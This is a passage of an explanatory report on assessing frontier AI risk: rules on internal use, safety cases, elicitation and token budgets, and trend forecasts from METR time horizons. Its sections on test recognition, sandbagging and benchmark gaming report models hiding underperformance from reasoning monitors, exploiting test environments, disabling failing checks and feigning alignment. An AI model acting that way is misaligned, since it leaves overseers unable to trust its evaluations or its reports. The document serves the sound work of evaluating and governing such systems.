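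Meta tests a model with the tools planned for its deployment, before adding safeguards, and uses the result to set a risk level. It then assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Its published reports therefore cover two of Heron's rows, and they include evidence from any internal use before release. Meta sends its separate report on internal use only to the authorities, and only "as appropriate", so outside readers may never see it.

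The flexible wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for an earlier version of its policy. The reviewers scored written commitments, not practice, so a company might manage risk better or worse than its score suggests.

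### Legal duties on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost the same text on the internal use of frontier models. Both require developers to describe in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule".

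The statutory wording is broader than OpenAI's scope clause because it would cover the risk from an employee using an internal model to plan an attack, even if the model had not circumvented anything. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer has to publish its own approach and follow it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its plan, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer therefore takes on less legal risk if it keeps its plan vague.

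The law is less clear in the European Union, where the AI Act does not specify whether its duties for models with systemic risk extend to internal use. The code of practice partly fills this gap for companies that sign it by defining "use" to include use "by the Signatory". Signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research. They must also protect against insiders and against models that sabotage the company's work or copy themselves out of its systems, and tell the European AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or test other models.

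The EU's approach follows one model through its life, while the American laws start with the developer's general method for managing risk. A regulator can use a file on one model to see how that model's risks have changed since training. Such a file is less suited to a company that runs dozens of similar, short-lived variants.

### A common standard for internal models

Delaney and colleagues propose a way of reporting to regulators that would satisfy all three sets of rules and is also meant to cope with short-lived variants. The developer first compares its internal systems with its public ones, and an internal system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than any the developer has released. It might do so because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If several similar models qualify, the developer can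 report on the riskiest and explain why the argument covers the others.

The developer then makes a safety case, a structured argument that the internal use is acceptably safe. It considers two sources of harm, the AI itself and malicious insiders, and examines three factors for each:

- **Means:** whether the model or insider has the ability to cause harm, including the ability to do so covertly.
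- **Motive:** whether the model or insider is inclined to cause harm.
- **Opportunity:** whether access rights, monitoring and other controls leave room for undetected harm.

If any factor becomes more worrying, the developer has 14 days to send an update. The developer must send a comprehensive report after a serious loss of confidence in the safety case, or a shorter report on what has changed after a partial loss. An unforeseen serious incident also requires a new safety case. If nothing triggers a report for three months, the developer sends a routine one.

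Under this approach, the version of Heron without filters would be in scope and need a safety case because it is riskier than the public product. Fixing a bug in one of its tools would not require an update to the safety case, but allowing it to change the company's training code would, because this gives it a new opportunity for sabotage even if its test scores stay the same.

The three factors also help show how long a safety case will last. Arguments that a model lacks the means weaken as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity require repeated attempts to break the controls. The authors expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, but these are hard to support because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

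One weakness is the proposed standard of acceptable risk, which would require developers to argue that internal use adds little to the risk from publicly available AI. If a competitor released a dangerous model, that argument would become easier to make, even though the internal model would be as dangerous as before. Anthropic avoids this problem in its reports by estimating both the risk its systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

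The guide also recommends putting the details of protections against insiders in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could use them. This is sensible, but it would prevent outsiders from checking half of the safety case.

### The coverage of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began by assessing single models. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4. The company later promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

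The first company-wide report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed that month. It considers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, but most of the analysis is about Opus 4.6, then the most capable of them. The part on known chemical and biological weapons also discusses Sonnet 4, the strongest model with the weaker of two levels of protection. Other passages examine a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and a model for government customers.

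This approach saves work, but it relies on choosing the right main model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, so Opus 4.6 was not the company's strongest model for long. In April, Anthropic published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview that focused on harmful actions the model might take by itself.

The August report covers the situation on 15 July and came out on 14 August, at the end of the 30 days the policy allows. It includes Model 2 and a second internal model, similar in ability to the Mythos models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, the misalignment assessment covers only present models, although it considers how they might corrupt the training of later ones. He would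 have liked it to project the risk from future models as well.

The report also disclosed a lapse that no test of a model would have found. Over eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor exchanges with its models with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone studying the public product would have credited the company with filters that were missing from a large part of the models' use.

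### Weighing the company against the model

Such cases are the main argument for assessing the whole company. METR, an evaluation group, ran a pilot in which it studied internal models and nonpublic information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that periodic company assessments are a more promising way to assess misalignment risk than assessments of single models at release.

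A model is easier to retest and compare with others than a whole company is. Two laboratories can run the same version with the same tools and tasks, and investigate any differences in their results. They can also rank models from different companies. A company changes its staff, permissions, monitoring and models between assessments, so nobody can repeat an earlier assessment under the same conditions. "Low" risk may also mean different things at different companies, because each defines its own categories.

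Much of the evidence for a company-wide verdict is also confidential. METR, an outside reviewer, relied partly on documents that the public cannot see. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the Risk Reports for improving transparency but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

Assessing the whole company works poorly for open-weight models, because most of their use happens where the developer cannot observe it. An assessor learns more about these models by testing them directly, without safeguards.

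For closed models, it is better to assess the whole company when the danger comes from misaligned agents or misuse by insiders, because these risks depend on access and monitoring. Company assessments are harder to compare, but an assessor can make them somewhat more comparable by including repeatable tests of the strongest model the company uses internally and the strongest one it sells. If the two results differ widely, a favourable verdict on the model it sells does not apply to the company as a whole.

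Governments and scientific panels often have no access to a company's internal models. The 2025 edition of the international report acknowledged that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". An assessor without that access should write "no public system we tested could do this" instead of "current systems cannot do this".

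## Testing today's systems at full strength

Even the careful statement "no public system we tested could do this" depends on how hard the assessor tried to get the systems to succeed. A system that passes a sound test has the ability being tested, but a system may fail a test even if it has the ability, because it had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing power. A score on a sound test therefore shows the least that a system can do.

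Elicitation is assessors' term for bringing out a model's full ability. A test with too little elicitation can miss what a model can do now. It is also a poor guide to the near future, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after the assessment, without retraining it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

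### How a finished model gains ability

Users can write better prompts, for example by including a few solved problems. They can connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line, or build agent software that splits a task among several copies of the model. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. They can also give it more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, by letting it work longer or try repeatedly.

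*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the techniques available at the time. It uses training compute as a common unit, because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge test. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60% on a test, and 70% with a new tool. If reaching 70% without the tool would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5. In general, the gain is C′/C, where C is the model's training compute and C′ is the training compute that would give the same improvement through training alone.

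The team took its data from other papers, so it could often calculate only a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

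| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| Agent software (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
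| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a verifier | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | The same |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so at those rates fine-tuning it would have cost less than $500,000, or less than $5,000 in the cheapest cases. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model.

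These figures are dated. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and could not say how far the techniques add up or how the gains change as models grow. Developers have since built some of the techniques into training. Reasoning models now work through problems step by step without being asked, so prompting them to do it probably adds much less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave a range of five to twenty times in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), but it was citing earlier research.

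### Scores rise with the token budget

The best recent measurements are of inference compute, which evaluators usually count in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team, most of them at AISI, let each model submit answers repeatedly and had it summarise its earlier work when the transcript became too long. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the level typical of published tests to the team's larger one.

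| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
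| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench scores barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The gains in software were also small, but this is because published tests already allow large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely.

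A tight token budget limits agents most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore stops an agent partway through the long tasks.

The cap also shortens a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the best models' time horizon on AISI's self-contained hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

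Low caps are still useful for comparing models. AISI kept the 2.5-million cap and simple agent software for this purpose because, without the cap, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. However, a capped score is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Newer models get more out of a large token budget, so a fixed cap can also hide progress. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models needed between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of the institute's tasks. As tokens become cheaper, more people will be able to afford such budgets, so a high-budget score today also roughly forecasts what ordinary users will be able to do later.

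The gains from extra tokens do shrink. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents kept improving as their budget grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but eventually splitting the tokens among several separate attempts worked better than making one long attempt. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were asked to train other models. On one set of mathematics problems, the agents made about 90% of their improvement in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining roughly 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder problems, they kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one. When results level off, they therefore show the limit of one set-up, which better agent software might still raise.

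### A test protocol

An assessor can build a protocol from two guides. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's members test for dangerous abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contains advice for outside evaluators, issued on behalf of ten governments and institutions.

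The assessor first picks the model version, tools, agent software and settings. The model should be the one due for release or a very similar one. AISI matches its elicitation to the attacker it has in mind, since a lone amateur has less skill and computing power than a state's hackers.

Finding good settings takes trial and error, and if an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The International Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator does not look at the last set until the tuning is over.

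To assess misuse, the assessor next switches off the safeguards. Some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for this purpose, sometimes trained further in the ability of concern, because even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals. An evaluator who has only the normal version can count each refusal as if the model had succeeded at the task. OpenAI does this in some of its tests to get a conservative upper bound, according to its system card, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

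The third step is to raise the token budget until scores level off. To estimate the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by the base-10 log of 2 (about 0.3). They treat a gain below 1 point as weak growth. If a model scores 62 with 25 million tokens and 65 with 50 million, the gain is 3 / 0.3 = 10 points, so the assessor should keep raising the budget. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in a set of hacking tests were still improving at 50 million.

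The criterion is so strict that one or two late successes could change whether the curve counts as level. A rate of 1 point corresponds to a difference of 0.3 points between half and full budget, which is 1.5 successes in 500 attempts.

At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. An evaluator who runs out of money before the score levels off should report it as a lower bound and state the budget.

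Irregular proposes cost per success as another guide to the token budget. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a small budget it is high. It falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success indicates what a thrifty attacker would spend. A government with one important target might spend far more.

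The assessor then compares the results with what people can do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests choosing participants with the right expertise and giving them reasonable time, access to outside resources and a reason to do well. For misuse, the most useful comparison is between people with the model and people with only ordinary resources, such as web searches. If novices with the model still do far worse than experts on a step required for an attack, developers can take this as evidence that the step remains an obstacle. The group with the model should include people experienced with AI models, because others may fail for lack of prompting skill.

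Finally, the assessor lists what they did not try, such as fine-tuning, larger budgets or several models in combination. One model may be good at ideas and another at carrying them out, so two models that each fail a test might pass it together. The assessor should also explain why the model failed. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of cause: easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt; limits that some attackers could overcome in some situations; and fundamental constraints. Only a fundamental constraint is good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

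### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can during testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were asked which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, they would pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

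Those models were answering a direct question. How often models say unprompted that they are being tested varies greatly with the test. Li and colleagues cite a rate of up to a third for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in tests for scheming, and a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a rate of about 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured rates below 5% for 11 of 15 models. All these figures are minimums for how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it.

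Recognising a test is most damaging when the test measures propensity, since a model may behave well only because it has noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment for this reason. But Anthropic found that although Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, the effects on its behaviour have so far been only modest.

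A capability test goes wrong only if the model also acts on what it has noticed. It may cheat, which raises the score, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without alerting the monitors that read its reasoning. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows that Astra can hide underperformance, but not that it tends to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may train models to defeat tests for dangerous abilities.

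Many models from 2025 and 2026 can recognise tests, but there is much less evidence that they sandbag without being instructed to. Even the possibility of sandbagging weakens a finding that a model lacks an ability. *The Evaluation Differential* sorts safety claims by whether they still hold when a model recognises tests. "This model can write a working exploit" generally holds, because the model has written one, whether or not it recognised the test. "This model is below the danger threshold" may be false if the model can deliberately underperform.

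An assessor can check for scores that are oddly low given the model's general ability, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a possible sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or of a faulty test. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks may also reveal a hidden ability. If neither check finds anything, the assessor can write that the model did not show the ability and that there was no sign of sandbagging, which is a weaker claim than that the model lacks the ability.

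### How benchmarks overstate ability

Scores can also be too high. Researchers call the difference between a model's results in tests and its performance in practice the evaluation gap.

Leaked answers are one reason a test score can overstate a model's ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already seen the older flaws, so it built a new version with flaws from June to August 2026. If the model had seen them, the perfect score would be weak evidence of how it would do with unfamiliar flaws.

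Models can also pass a test without solving the task. Examples from the International Network include looking up the answers online, disabling a check that fails, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can prevent some of this by cutting off internet access and detect more by reading the transcripts.

Test tasks that are simpler than real attacks are harder to correct for. A typical hacking exercise has a clear goal and a known solution, and often nobody is defending the target. Biology benchmarks leave out obstacles such as restricted materials and specialised facilities. Even realistic trials give participants a goal and a laboratory, which an attacker would have to find alone.

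A model's result also depends on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, which raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from about 24% for the first answer to about 42%. The higher figure is realistic only if the user can recognise a correct answer. A hacker can see that an attack has worked, but someone who asks for medical advice often cannot tell which of several answers is best.

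### Reporting both errors as a range

The two kinds of error do not reliably cancel out. A small budget may lower a score by 5 points while leaked answers raise it by 30. An assessor can show both errors by reporting a low and a high figure, each with the conditions that produced it.

The hypothetical model Heron solved 67 of 100 hacking tasks as an agent with its filters off. Suppose the assessor adds 100 new tasks of similar difficulty and tests Heron under three sets of conditions.

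| Conditions | Published tasks solved | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, ordinary budget | 67 | 46 |
| Best answer, budget at which scores level off | 82 | 61 |
| The same, counting refusals as successes | 85 | 64 |

The assessor should report a range of 46 to 64. Both ends come from the new tasks, because leaked answers have probably inflated the scores in the other column. With only 100 tasks, each figure also has a sampling error of about 10 points either way. The developer classes Heron as dangerous if it scores above 50, so someone who reported only the 46 would have called it safe. Because the range extends above 50, the assessor cannot rule out that it is dangerous.

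The low figure better indicates what a casual user would get, and the high figure what a determined attacker could achieve. Neither is a firm limit, because Heron might do better with an untried technique, or if it was holding back during the test, and might do worse against a network that someone is defending. The assessor cannot put numbers on these possibilities from the test alone, so the report should describe them beside the range for whoever sets a safety margin.

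## Extending measured trends to the next systems

Heron's range of 46 to 64 describes one model on one date. To estimate how its successors will perform, an assessor extends a trend that has been steady from one model to the next. The trend can relate performance to training compute, which gives an estimate for a training run of a given size, or to time, which gives an estimate for a given month.

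### From compute to a task score

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss, or training error, measures how wrong the predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, and a scaling law describes the fall:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect model cannot predict exactly what a writer will put next. A is the size of the removable part when C equals 1, and a controls how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. If a is 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part by about a fifth.

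An assessor who wants to know whether a model can write working malware learns little from its loss. The second step converts the loss into a task score, usually with an S-curve:

S(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

S is the share of tasks the model solves, L₀ is the loss at which it solves half of them, k is the steepness of the curve around that point, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

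Suppose a developer trains three small models and arrives at E = 1.7, A = 1, a = 0.1, k = 20 and L₀ = 2.2, with C in units of 10^21 FLOP. The last two rows of the table are forecasts.

| Training compute, in FLOP | Loss | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.70 | 0% |
| 10^22 | 2.49 | 0.3% |
| 10^23 | 2.33 | 7% |
| 10^24 | 2.20 | 49% |
| 10^25 | 2.10 | 88% |

The loss falls by a little less with each increase in compute, while the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. This makes the second step of the forecast much more sensitive to error than the first. If the true loss at 10^24 FLOP is 2.22 instead of 2.20, an error of less than 1%, the score drops from 49% to 40%. The developer must also estimate k and L₀ from three models that solve almost nothing, so a few lucky successes could shift the whole curve.

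### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI published a forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss. Before training ended, OpenAI also recorded a forecast of GPT-4's performance on all but the 15 hardest exercises in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. This forecast used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and it was also close to the result.

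Extending the trend from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4 on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was a sensible decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on the task than smaller ones, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

The forecast worked for a family of models that one company had trained in the same way, and outsiders rarely have such a family to study. It also dates from a time when most improvement came from the initial training run, and its formula doesn't account for later training or inference compute.

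### Trends across published models

Outsiders can extend trends using models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this with about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They first reduced each model's results on standard benchmarks to a few combined scores. Within a family of models, these scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained more ability from the same compute than others. They then used an S-curve to relate the combined scores to performance on the task of interest. This method let them predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests and the results of weaker models.

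In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. The method they chose for their forecasts does not need compute figures, which companies often keep secret. It predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. The Elo rating is a score based on people's choices between the answers of competing models.

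The Epoch Capabilities Index can also serve as the intermediate measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that a rise of about five points has gone with a doubling in the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. If that relationship holds, Astra would complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as Sol does (2^(4/5)) with the same reliability.

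Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index but trails it by three, 164 to 167, on software engineering alone. A forecast for software tasks could therefore put either model ahead, depending on which index the forecaster uses.

### How METR measures time horizons

The rule of five points refers to METR's time horizons, now the most widely used measure for trend forecasts. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

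METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks it relies on expert estimates or on timings from quality checks. A model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

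p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. When t = h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is h divided by 4^(1/b).

The 50% and 80% horizons can grow at very different rates. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled in three months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. In the formula, b fell from about 0.8 to 0.6, so the curve became flatter.

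The method partly causes this. METR (2026) notes that its curve has only two adjustable values and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon even if it is no worse at short ones.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

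### When the tasks became too easy

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it completes. By 2026 it was running short of tasks that the best models failed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only 5 of those 31.

The table gives METR's estimates on the enlarged set, except for GPT-6 Astra, which METR tested on a newer one.

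| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | Mid-2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week | Not in press reports |

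GPT-5's horizon is over an hour longer on this task set than on the old one. Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

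GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating, such as exploiting vulnerabilities in the test. METR (2026) detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. A third treatment gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to figures collected by Tabbit (2026). Depending on the treatment, a forecaster could use Sol to argue that progress had stopped since February or that it had accelerated sharply.

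METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new measurements include much longer tasks, but METR estimated most of the human completion times instead of measuring them.

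### Seven months or three

The forecast in the 2026 edition of the international report depends heavily on the doubling time. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. They assumed that task length doubles every seven months and expected agents to complete tasks of several days by 2030. December 2025 to January 2030 is 49 months, or seven doublings, which would turn half an hour into 64 hours, or eight working days.

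Figures that the UK government published four months later give a much faster rate. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with around 50% success rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. At this rate, a task length of half an hour in December 2025 would grow to about 41,000 hours by January 2030, or some 20 years of one person's work.

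Both rates go back to METR's data. The main difference is the starting date, as METR's January estimates show.

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (range 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, so a trend that starts in March 2024 begins just after a period of almost no growth. Moving the start back a year, to the first GPT-4, lengthens the British doubling time from three months to 4.7, although the horizons barely change. The doubling time also depends on the uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 at the end of the trend. Measured from March 2024, it is 3.7 months if that model's true horizon was 5 hours and 2.3 months if it was 66 hours.

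The international report's half-hour and the British 12 hours also refer to different success rates. "Reliably" in the international report fits METR's 80% horizons, since Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, whereas the British figures are for 50%. Plotting both on one trend line would show an apparent 24-fold increase in about two months. Growth rates are easier to compare across success rates, because METR finds very similar long-run trends at both.

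The table compares later results with projections from Opus 4.5 at both doubling times. Opus 4.5 was one of the last models before the international report's evidence cut-off. In the table, GPT-6 Astra is dated September 2026 and a working week is 40 hours.

| Success rate and start | Later model | Seven-month doubling | Three-month doubling | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, from 27 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 44 minutes | 1 hour 26 minutes | About 4 hours |
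| 50%, from 5 hours 20 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7 hours | 11 hours | 12 hours |
| 50%, from 5 hours 20 minutes | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 hours | 54 hours | About 40 hours |

The seven-month projection was too low each time. The Opus 4.6 result alone would not show this, because 7 hours lies within its error range. The other two gaps are larger, although some of the difference arises because METR used different task sets for the start and end points. The three-month projection was more accurate at 50% success, though slightly too high by September. At 80% success, even that projection was too low, probably in part because Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was unusually low relative to its general ability.

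So agents could complete tasks of several days in 2026, but with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the last figure above is 4 hours. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 64 hours around June 2027, two and a half years earlier than on the seven-month trend.

### Why the slope can change

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives tenfold as the recent annual growth and about threefold as the annual growth before 2024. The post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because the rapid gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute might be temporary. METR's November figures do not yet show a slowdown.

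METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have predicted about half the progress that followed.

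The next forecast depends on why progress has accelerated. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope may continue to steepen. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and a company cannot increase its spending growth indefinitely. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

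### Other forecasts and their outcomes

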